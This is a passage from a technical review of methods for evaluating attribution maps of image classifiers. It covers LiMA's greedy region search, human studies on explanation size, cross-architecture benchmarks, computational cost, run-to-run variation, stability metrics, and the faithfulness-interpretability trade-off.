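Some methods search directly for the smallest sufficient set of regions. Shitole and colleagues defined a minimal sufficient explanation as a small part of the image that preserves at least 90% of the model's confidence in the complete image. The four-patch image has two such sets, {a, c} and {b, c}, which are easy to find by hand. But a real image divided into 49 regions has about 563 trillion subsets, too many to test, so Shitole and colleagues used a beam search, which extends only the most promising sets at each step.

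Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, rank all the regions instead, so that the user can stop at any number and have a good explanation of that size. Their method, LiMA, first divides the image, by default into 49 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The user can also choose a regular grid or the object-like regions that the Segment Anything model produces.

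LiMA then needs a way to compare sets of regions. For a set S, it computes

F(S) = 20 × consistency + 5 × collaboration + 0.05 × confidence + 0.01 × effectiveness

Consistency is the similarity between the network's internal features for an image showing only S and the features that represent the target class. Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for an image with S removed. These two terms correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively. Confidence is high when the network spreads little probability over other classes. Effectiveness adds up the distance from each region in S to the most similar other region in S, which discourages near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues chose the weights for the four terms from experience, partly because the terms have different scales.

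The search is greedy, so at each step it adds the region that raises F the most, and it never removes one. The four-patch image illustrates this with the first two terms, using the class score in place of feature similarity. Patch a alone gives 20 × 0.7 + 5 × (1 − 1.0) = 14, the same as b, while c gives 20 × 0.4 + 5 × (1 − 0.7) = 9.5. After a, adding c raises F to 21.5, while adding b raises it only to 17. Patch b is added third, because removing a, b and c together leaves no evidence. The result is Map 1. If the weights of 20 and 5 were swapped, c would come first, with 8 against 3.5 for a. The patch that looks most important therefore depends on the weight given to sufficiency relative to comprehensiveness.

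A complete greedy ranking of 49 regions evaluates 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 sets. LiMA reduces this to 805 by filling the ranking from both ends. In each round it adds the best region to the front, then takes eight of the worst candidates and moves one of them to the back. On the ImageBind model, this cut the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds, the reported speed-up of 1.6 times. It also lowered the insertion score from 0.81 to 0.75 and barely changed the deletion score.

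Greedy search is mathematically guaranteed to come close to the best set only if each region adds less as the set grows. Neural networks often break this rule, for example when two regions add little separately but a lot together. Chen and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee and rely on experiments.

LiMA's reported improvements across the paper's comparisons averaged 36.3% for insertion and 39.6% for deletion. On CLIP, which matches images with text, LiMA scored 0.74 on insertion and 0.09 on deletion, compared with 0.53 and 0.16 for RISE.

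However, these gains partly reflect the search objective. The consistency term rewards a set that produces a strong response by itself, which is what insertion measures, and the collaboration term rewards roughly what deletion measures. LiMA did less well on μFidelity, a correlation test that the search doesn't target. On a ResNet-101 network, it scored 0.42, behind the plain gradient (0.46) and HSIC-Attribution, another masking method (0.58). Chen and colleagues point out that μFidelity assumes additive effects, so this result doesn't show that LiMA's maps are worse, but it does suggest that the size of LiMA's advantage depends on the test.

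LiMA also shows that a small set with a high score does not always explain what the model did. Chen and colleagues took photographs that CLIP had misclassified and searched for regions that would produce the correct answer. With at most a quarter of the image visible, the highest confidence in the correct class averaged 0.64 for LiMA and 0.27 for RISE. Such regions show what could have led the model to the right answer, but the features that misled it may be elsewhere in the image. Chen and colleagues therefore call these regions counterfactual evidence.

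### Whether people understand smaller explanations better

The most direct test of explanation length used text. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), participants read extracts from film reviews and predicted whether a model had labelled each review positive or negative. Some extracts came from a model that selects important words up to a chosen length, and others were random. When the extracts contained only 10% of the text, participants were right 61% of the time with the selected words and 63% with the random ones. The benefit of longer extracts began to level off only at about 40% of the text. The shortest explanations clearly didn't help, though the two-point gap is too small to show that they were harmful.

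Studies that vary the number of features have mixed results. An earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predict a model's output better if the model uses fewer features. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models and found no evidence that the number of features mattered. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. The two findings are compatible, because having fewer numbers to combine makes a model's output easier to work out but may not make its accuracy easier to judge. The second study also shows that such experiments can easily mislead. With random explanations, participants were right in 49.5% of cases on data with many features but 60.2% on data with few, probably because the displayed errors happened to point to the right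 answer more often on the data with few features.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) has better evidence for the premise. Annotators saw five randomly chosen features that a classifier used to recognise a class, then guessed which image would get the highest probability for that class. They succeeded when the classifier's last layer was sparse, using only a few features, but when it was dense, combining many, they were right 35.6% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. However, the experiment changed the model as well as the explanation, since five features cover much of what the sparse layer does but very little of what the dense one does. The result supports building models that rely on less evidence, but gives no reason to think that a shorter map of the same dense model would help.

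Experiments on feature visualisation also help test whether concise evidence is easier to understand. Supporters of synthetic images say that they isolate what a unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a dog contains eyes, ears and fur all at once. If conciseness helps, the synthetic images should have an advantage over photographs.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) found that photographs helped people predict what activates a unit better than synthetic images did. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Their accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs that strongly activated the unit, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without references, their accuracy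 was close to the 50% expected by chance.

A second experiment varied the number of reference images. With one, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, it rose to 91% and 72%. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

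On a harder task, photographs lost their advantage over synthetic images, and neither kind of image was more helpful than the other. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which requires some understanding of what causes the unit to respond. The study recruited 323 people online, and its two first authors also did the task as experts.

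Average accuracy was 68% with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference images. People can evidently guess a good deal without reference images, for instance by assuming that the main object matters. Other reference images, including ordinary photographs, gave 66% to 67%, so feature visualisations had no substantial advantage. One alternative, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, comes close to a test of conciseness. Online participants were no more accurate with the blurred photographs (66%) than with intact ones (67%), and took about 9 seconds per answer instead of 6.

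In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 people pairs of explanations and asked which one better explained a prediction. The 4,970 responses covered six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM++, a more compact relative of Grad-CAM. For images, people chose explanation by example in 89.6% of the comparisons that included it. This method displays the training images that produce the most similar activations in the network. It produces no map, so entropy and the Gini index can't score it. People also preferred it for audio (70.9%) and heart recordings (84.8%), but for text they preferred LIME's highlighted words (70.4%). These preferences should not count as evidence of understanding, because three pictures of ships may make the label "ship" look reasonable without showing what the network relied on.

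The best level of detail also depends on the model. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers from its attribution maps. Plain gradient maps worked worst on a dataset where the model relied on the background, because they looked noisy. They worked best on photographs of leaves, because the model seemed to use the edge or veins of the leaf, which were too fine for the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and occlusion to single out. A conciseness score computed from the maps alone cannot account for this dependence on the model.

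Presentation may matter as much as the amount of information. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a display that contains much more information than a heat map because it shows how different combinations of regions affect a classifier's confidence. It improved people's understanding of the classifier but took them 70% longer on average. An earlier version had overwhelmed them and brought no improvement. Adding arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to layout.

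Recent studies still do not show how the size of an explanation affects its interpretability for images. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much an explanation improved predictions of a question-answering model's answers as it grew from one item to three. Adding sentences increased the improvement. The other kinds of explanation also improved predictions, but adding items did not increase their benefit. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared explanations with three and six factors, but for tabular data. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used heat maps on time series and varied their overlap with the true evidence from 55% to 100%, but kept their size fixed. Its participants learned to predict an AI's classifications in 20 trials with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it. This design could be adapted to test the effect of size for images. If different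 groups saw 5%, 20% and 50% of the same ranked map, any difference in accuracy would be due to the size of the explanation.

### The defence of the proxy

A program can score the conciseness of 5,000 maps in seconds by computing their entropy, while a study with people needs recruitment, payment and checks for careless answers. The same map also gets the same score every time.

A stronger argument is that people are poor judges of maps. *H-Sets* (2026) and *Smaller is Better* (2025) cite human bias in visual assessment to justify numerical measures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain how this bias can arise in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Gradient methods emphasise edges, and people find edges striking, so the maps look sensible even if they reveal nothing about the model. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clownfish, a rival method's map seemed to locate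 the fish better than LiMA's, but the model did not respond to the regions that the map ranked highest. The model recognised the fish more readily when parts of the background were visible too.

The argument works against asking people whether a map looks right, but much less well against asking them to predict what the model will do, because a map that merely matches their expectations won't help them if the model behaves differently. Leavitt and Morcos call for controlled experiments with people as well as more quantification, and they cite two such experiments on saliency maps. One found no improvement in people's predictions, and the other found only a weak one. An entropy score is free of the viewer's bias, but using it to score interpretability still depends on the designer's belief that smaller is better.

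An automatic measure is easier to trust if researchers have checked it against human ratings. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, did this for concepts, which are patterns in a language model's internal activations. Their measure scores a concept as readable if the words that activate it most have similar meanings. It correlated highly with human ratings, and it can use more than 2,000 text samples per concept, compared with fewer than 20 for a human rater. They also rejected four measures that gave inconsistent results, including two versions of their own.

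Entropy and the Gini index would pass the consistency check because they are fixed formulas, but they would also need to match how people think of complexity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that entropy may not. Until someone has tested this on image maps, the safest way to use conciseness is as *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps* recommends, preferring the more compact of two maps only when they are equally correct and equally sensitive to the class. Under that rule, a map that puts 0.7 on patch d could not be preferred for its compactness alone.

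## Applicability: architectures, cost and reproducibility

The three parts of applicability need separate measures. A benchmark can count the architectures a method runs on, count or time its passes through the network, and compare the maps from repeated runs.

### Methods that run but return the wrong map

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 attribution methods to eight image classifiers and scored the resulting maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on faithfulness, localisation, robustness, conciseness and computing time. The classifiers included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with an extra "class token" that collects the information for the prediction. The other six were newer transformers with modified attention. Swin-B, for example, confines attention to small windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT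 use linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less computation.

Eleven methods ran on all eight networks. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, have scores only for ViT-B/16. Rollout uses the attention between the class token and the patches, and the other seven networks have no class token. The AttnLRP software would have returned maps for the newer transformers without an error, by falling back on generic rules. Nishankar and colleagues left those entries blank because the maps would not have come from AttnLRP.

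Some methods return a map that contains no information. Grad-CAM++ gave a constant map for 78 of 100 photographs on MaxViT-S, which spreads attention over the whole image. The method weights the feature maps by a fraction whose denominator sums second and third derivatives of the class score. When attention links all the patches, these terms can cancel and bring the denominator close to zero.

On some architectures, a method can also become equivalent to another. Guided backpropagation is the plain gradient with negative gradients discarded at every ReLU. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) tested both on ImageNet photographs with two transformers, and their scores were the same to three decimal places on four of the six measures. The likely reason is that these transformers contain no ReLUs, so no gradients are discarded. A user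 who chose guided backpropagation for its results on convolutional networks would get a plain gradient map from such a transformer.

### Whether rankings carry over to transformers

Nishankar and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. The first was the Pointing Game, with a box around the object as the target. The boxes are large and central, so a random pixel falls inside 61% of the time. The second, stricter measure was the share of all attribution that falls within the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map. The table gives both scores for five of the methods, with the Pointing Game first. VarGrad maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, while SmoothGrad maps the average.

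| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

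Grad-CAM is joint best on ResNet-50 and worst on EfficientViT-B2, where its Pointing Game score is below that of a random pixel. EfficientViT has a final grid of features that Grad-CAM can use, but linear attention seems to spread the features evenly across it. In a sample of 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across the grid in EfficientViT as in Swin. The peak of the Grad-CAM map then often lands away from the object.

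The average rank correlation between the Pointing Game rankings was 0.35 across all pairs of networks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The correlations are low partly because of a ceiling effect: eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so tiny differences decide their order. This effect can't explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT, because Grad-CAM also fails there on the stricter measure, which has no such ceiling.

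These results concern localisation, which is a poor guide to faithfulness if a network relies on the background. Nishankar and colleagues also computed the correlation between attributions and output changes, but every average fell between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). This is probably because they tested each image with only 20 random removals of 224 values each, which hardly change an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If attributions and output changes were unrelated, correlations based on 20 removals would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The observed standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.25, so the test measured little except chance. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that localisation rankings do not carry over from convolutional networks to all transformers, but it does not show whether faithfulness rankings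 do.

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues is more informative about faithfulness. It compares 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP's image encoder, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. For each dataset, they ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 but next to last on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP.

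On ImageNet, a method's rank on a convolutional network predicted its rank on a transformer well for the insertion test, but barely for sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The rank correlations between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base were 0.86 for insertion, 0.41 for deletion and 0.13 for sensitivity. Guided backpropagation, which had turned into the plain gradient, lost the most places on insertion.

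Rankings changed more on medical images. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad did best for eye scans, guided backpropagation for skin and the plain gradient for ultrasound. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans. Some of these leads are small. The two best methods on CT scans had an average rank of 4.83, compared with 6 for a method ranked at random among the 11. The ultrasound result comes from a single dataset with 156 test images. The networks for medical images were trained differently from those for ImageNet, so differences between the networks may partly explain the changes in ranking.

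The average ranks also count one result twice, because two of the six measures have identical scores throughout the ImageNet results. Kowsar and colleagues say that ViT-Base and CLIP use the same architecture with 32-pixel patches, and so attribute the differences between them to training. But their supplement lists a version of ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, so patch size could be part of the explanation.

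### Structural distance from the model

If rankings change with the architecture, it would help to predict which method suits which network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) proposes that a map's faithfulness depends on the method's structural distance from the way the model reaches its decision. Attention rollout is close to a transformer because it uses the matrices that move information between patches. Grad-CAM is further from a convolutional network because it reconstructs importance from gradients. A coarser map also counts as more distant.

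They tested the idea on wafer maps, small images showing the faulty chips on a silicon wafer. They trained four networks to recognise eight defect patterns, or the absence of defects, and paired each network with the method that seemed most natural for it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The last column is for photographs of industrial products and materials from the MVTec AD dataset.

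| Network and method | Wafers, removed pixels set to zero | Wafers, removed pixels blurred | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Only the first of the three columns of scores fits the prediction. Rollout loses its lead when pixels are blurred, and it comes last on the product photographs. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the right fill for wafers because it is the value of the empty background, whereas blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the network to recognise. This argument is reasonable for wafers but does not apply to the photographs.

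Even the favourable result may be due to map resolution rather than the method's distance from the model. The ViT-Tiny map has 256 cells, while the Grad-CAM map for Swin-Tiny has only four on these small images. Four cells are too few to pick out a small defect, however close the method is to the model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that distance and resolution vary together in their comparison.

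Jia and colleagues also ran RISE, which uses nothing from inside the network, on all four models. On wafers with zero fill, it scored between 0.09 and 0.13, better than every method designed for the architecture. This supports the narrower claim that the differences in the first column come mainly from the methods rather than the networks. It also means that a method can be as structurally distant as possible from the model and still do well. They therefore present structural distance as a guide to compatibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. Their results suggest that it can't replace a test on the actual model and data.

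### Counting passes and measuring time

Most of a method's computation happens in its passes through the network. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes gradients from the output. The table shows how many passes each method typically needs to produce one map. The settings for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion come from Kowsar and colleagues, and those for RISE from Jia and colleagues. The times are averages that Nishankar and colleagues measured on a single graphics processor.

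| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access needed | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | Gradients | 0.03 s |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the chosen layer | Activations and gradients | 0.03 s |
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | Attention matrices | 0.04 s |
| SmoothGrad, 25 noisy copies | 25 | 25 | Gradients | 0.02 s |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | Gradients | 0.48 s |
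| Occlusion, 10-pixel squares | About 500 | 0 | Outputs | 11.0 s |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 0 | Outputs | 0.67 s |
| LIME | One per masked copy | 0 | Outputs | 1.49 s |

The time per pass can't be calculated, because Nishankar and colleagues do not report how many samples or steps their timed versions used. Some of the times are also odd. SmoothGrad computes the plain gradient several times, yet it took less time than a single plain gradient, perhaps because of start-up costs or differences in the software. Occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE, although RISE usually needs more passes, possibly because the software processed the RISE masks in large batches and the occluded images one at a time. Pass counts are easier to compare between studies, but times show how long a user with particular software and hardware would wait.

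Small differences in time per image add up over a dataset. At the measured speeds, computing maps for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about 22 minutes with Grad-CAM, 9 hours with RISE and more than 6 days with occlusion.

The computation a method needs also depends heavily on settings that its name doesn't reveal. Kowsar and colleagues combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. They report 50 steps for each of 25 noisy copies (1,250 gradient evaluations) in the main text, but 25 steps for each of 5 copies (125 evaluations) in the supplement. Someone trying to repeat the experiment could not tell which settings produced the scores.

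Feature visualisation needs one forward and one backward pass per optimisation step, so the 250 steps used in *IntActEval* require 250 of each. These passes are run once for each unit of the network rather than for each image, and the resulting picture can be reused until the weights change.

### Access to a deployed model

The access a method requires can matter more than its running time. During development, researchers usually have the weights and can compute any gradient. After deployment, a company may offer the model only through a service that returns predictions, either to protect the weights or because its customers need nothing else. Software that runs finished models on phones or in factories often leaves out the code for backward passes, since prediction doesn't require it. Gradient methods can't be used in either case, however little computation they need. Attention rollout can't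 be used through a prediction service either, because the service does not normally return attention matrices.

RISE, LIME and occlusion still work if the service returns a probability or score for each class, but they need many requests. If each request took a tenth of a second and they had to be sent one at a time, the 4,000 masks of RISE would take nearly seven minutes per image. The service might also charge for each request or limit their number. These methods are harder to use if the service returns only the predicted class, because most small changes to an image do not alter the class and so reveal nothing about the importance of the changed part.

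### Random variation at a fixed input

The plain gradient, Grad-CAM and occlusion are deterministic, so repeated runs give the same map apart from rounding differences. Maps from RISE, LIME and SmoothGrad vary between runs because these methods use random samples.

Suppose RISE shows each patch of the four-patch image with probability one half. Averaged over all 16 possible masks, patches a, b and c each get 0.85 and d gets 0.70. A run with 100 random masks would usually rank d last, but the order of a, b and c would depend on which masks were drawn. Using every mask would remove this variation, but that is impossible for a real image, since even an 8 × 8 grid has about 18 billion billion masks. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

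Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the software return the same map each time, which helps others check a result. But the seed is arbitrary, and a different one could produce a different map. To measure this variation, a tester has to run the method on the same image with several seeds and compare the maps. Nishankar and colleagues used a single seed, so their scores do not measure how much the random methods vary.

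### Robustness to small changes in the input

Kowsar and colleagues score robustness by sensitivity, which they define as

SENS = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

where g(x) is the map for image x and r limits the size of the change. In practice, a tester tries a few random changes and takes the largest effect.

A deterministic method is not necessarily robust. Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly 0 for ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its deterministic sliding window. But its sensitivity was 0.47 on ViT-Base, 0.49 on CLIP, and 0.90 for one set of CT images on a ResNet-50. The method is deterministic in all four cases, so determinism cannot explain the zero. An exact zero is also surprising because a small change to the image normally changes the network's outputs slightly, and the map with them.

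Random variation can also distort a robustness score. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Kowsar and colleagues found SmoothGrad much less robust than the plain gradient (0.77 against 0.48, where lower is better), while Nishankar and colleagues found the reverse (0.24 against 0.77). The random noise that SmoothGrad adds may explain the disagreement. If the software draws new noise for the map of the altered image, the two maps will differ even if the alteration itself has no effect. Reusing the same seed removes this variation. The two studies also differ in other settings, so the cause remains uncertain, but rerunning the method on the unchanged image would show how much the noise alone changes the map.

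### Comparing maps only where the prediction is unchanged

A map should change if the prediction does, since it then explains a different output. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare two maps only if the network's top class is the same for the original and the altered image. For an alteration τ and a set of images D, the retention rate is

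retention(τ) = (number of images x in D for which x and τ(x) get the same top class) / (number of images in D)

The experiment tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. It covered four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets. The alterations to the images were a 15° rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression.

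The suite compares each pair of maps in three ways:

- **Structural similarity (S)** compares the averages and variations of the two maps within small windows, and so responds to changes in the spatial pattern.
- **Rank agreement (R)** is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between all the values in the two maps.
- **Top overlap (J)** is the number of values in the top 100 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 100 of at least one.

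The composite score is the plain average, (S + R + J)/3. The results for ImageNet were as follows.

| Method | S | R | J | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

R is easy to misread because unrelated rankings score 0.5, not 0. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that integrated gradients largely preserves the order of importance, but its R of 0.603 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's J of 0.314 means that about 48 of the top 100 values were the same in both maps, compared with 11 for integrated gradients.

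Grad-CAM had the highest composite score for every network and dataset. Its coarse, smooth maps give it an advantage because small changes in the image hardly affect them. The treatment of rotated images may add to this advantage. If an object turns by 15°, its map should turn too, but the paper describes no step that turns the map back before the comparison. Without that step, a precise map that correctly follows the object would lose more points than a broad blob. LIME's low score may partly reflect random variation rather than fragility. Earlier studies that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite found that LIME's explanations vary between runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs on unaltered images to measure this variation.

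The retention rates are useful because they show how much evidence remains after the filter. On average, the top class stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after adding noise and 30.9% after rotation, but in only 1.0% after JPEG compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after shifting the image. The comparison between kinds of alteration is therefore mostly between rotation and noise.

Such low rates reflect the set-up more than attribution. For photographs from the COCO dataset, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the last layer of each network and did no training on that dataset, so the predictions may be close to arbitrary and therefore easy to change. The published rates also conflict. The average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest rates reported for the five alterations in any setting average only 40.8%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so it is hard to judge how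 much data each stability score is based on.

The filter also doesn't account for changes in confidence. A network's confidence in its top class could fall from 95% to 40% while the class stays the same, and a faithful map might then change for good reason. A stricter filter would limit the change in confidence too, but it would keep even fewer images.

High stability can also come from a map that doesn't depend on the image. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on ResNet18 put nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Its rank correlation with the position of the defects was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for attention rollout on ViT-Tiny. But the two methods' stability scores were almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.85.

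### Differences between software implementations

Two programs can implement the same method and return different maps, even without random sampling. Grad-CAM, for example, computes its map from a chosen layer, and a transformer has no obvious equivalent of the last convolutional layer. In ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch features receive no gradient and the software has to use an earlier point in the network.

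Nishankar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 1.94 for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a standard software library, and 0.27 with their own short implementation. They attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer, though the second measurement also used 100 images instead of 1,000. Lower sensitivity means greater robustness, so Grad-CAM ranks below integrated gradients, which scored 1.11, on the first measurement and well above it on the second. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who used a third implementation, found Grad-CAM more stable than integrated gradients on the same architecture.

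Fixing the seed or taking more samples does not remove differences between implementations. To detect them, a tester has to run at least two implementations on the same images and weights. For others to be able to repeat the result, a benchmark has to include the method's name, the software version, the layer and any adjustments to the map.

### What a single applicability number hides

Suppose a benchmark gives a method one point for running on all eight networks in the study by Nishankar and colleagues, one for taking less than two seconds per map, and one for returning the same map each time without a fixed seed. Attention rollout, occlusion and LIME would each get two points out of three. Rollout would lose a point because it runs on only one of the eight networks, occlusion because it takes 11 seconds per map, and LIME because its maps vary between runs.

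The equal scores would do little to help someone choose between rollout, occlusion and LIME. Rollout cannot be used on a Swin network, even with a faster computer. Occlusion would work on the same network if the user accepted the wait or a coarser map from larger squares. LIME would also work, and averaging several runs could reduce the variation, but even two runs at the measured speed would exceed the two-second limit.

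## Trade-offs between the criteria

Two criteria conflict unavoidably if no possible method could gain on one without losing on the other. Showing this requires an argument about all possible methods. Benchmark results aren't enough, because they cover only existing methods, and a new one might do better on both criteria.

### The argument from a complete description

Selvaraju and colleagues give such an argument for faithfulness and interpretability in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM:

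1. A visualisation is faithful if it accurately explains the function that the model has learned.
2. A fully faithful explanation would therefore be a description of the entire model.
3. For a deep network, that description is too complicated to read or draw.
4. So a more faithful visualisation is typically less interpretable, and vice versa.

The word "typically" is theirs, and they present the second step only as something one could argue. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make the same argument and quote a version by Søgaard, in which the best explanation minimises

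discrepancy from the model + λ × size of the explanation

where the weight λ sets how much a smaller explanation is worth. They add that the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs more detail than a user who is deciding whether to trust one prediction.

The first three steps describe one extreme, so the conclusion about less extreme cases does not follow from them. The table shows the best scores that any set of patches of a given size can achieve on the four-patch image. The first score column is for sufficiency and the second is for comprehensiveness.

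| Size of the set | Highest score from the set alone | Lowest score after removing the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 (a or b) | 0.7 (c) |
| 2 | 1.0 (a and c, or b and c) | 0.4 (a and b) |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 (a, b and c) |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Patches a and c alone restore the full score, so a third or fourth patch adds nothing to sufficiency. Comprehensiveness improves up to three patches, because the 0.6 that a and b share is lost only when both are removed. The conflict arises at smaller sizes, since no single patch can give more than 0.7. If the discrepancy is the score lost when only the chosen patches remain, the best choice under Søgaard's formula is two patches for λ below 0.3, one patch for λ between 0.3 and 0.6, and no patches for λ above 0.6.

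Allowing an explanation to have more parts never lowers the highest faithfulness it can reach, because smaller explanations are still allowed. But the maximum can stay the same, in which case choosing a smaller explanation need not reduce faithfulness. A method whose maps are less faithful than the best possible maps of their size can also become more faithful without producing larger ones.

An attribution map covers one prediction, so highlighting more pixels doesn't bring it closer to a description of the model, which covers every input. A viewer learns nothing about the weights from a map that highlights all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

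Selvaraju and colleagues also report results that count against a general conflict between faithfulness and interpretability. They multiplied Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, pixel by pixel, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. In one experiment, 43 people saw visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which kind each visualisation was for. Participants were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. To test faithfulness, the researchers compared the maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM therefore did better than guided backpropagation on both criteria, although the correlations are all low and occlusion misses redundant evidence.

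### Smoothness and surrogate models

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, offer a more mathematical account of the trade-off. They are concerned with how grainy a map looks, not with how much of the image it highlights. One can break a map down into waves of light and dark, much as one breaks a sound down into tones. Slow waves make broad blobs, and fast waves make the pixel-to-pixel grain of a plain gradient map. If S(ω) is the share of the map's variation at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

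EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

A smooth map has a low EF. Mehrpanah and colleagues convert the map's values to ranks before computing the EF, so the absolute size of the values doesn't matter.

Their measure of faithfulness uses the plain gradient as the reference. SmoothGrad's average over noisy images is the gradient of a different function, f̃(x), which is the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a function a surrogate model. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1, so its slope at x = 1.1 is zero. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, 40% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. SmoothGrad then reports a slope of 0.4, which is correct for f̃ but not for f. The explanation gap adds up such differences over the data:

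gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

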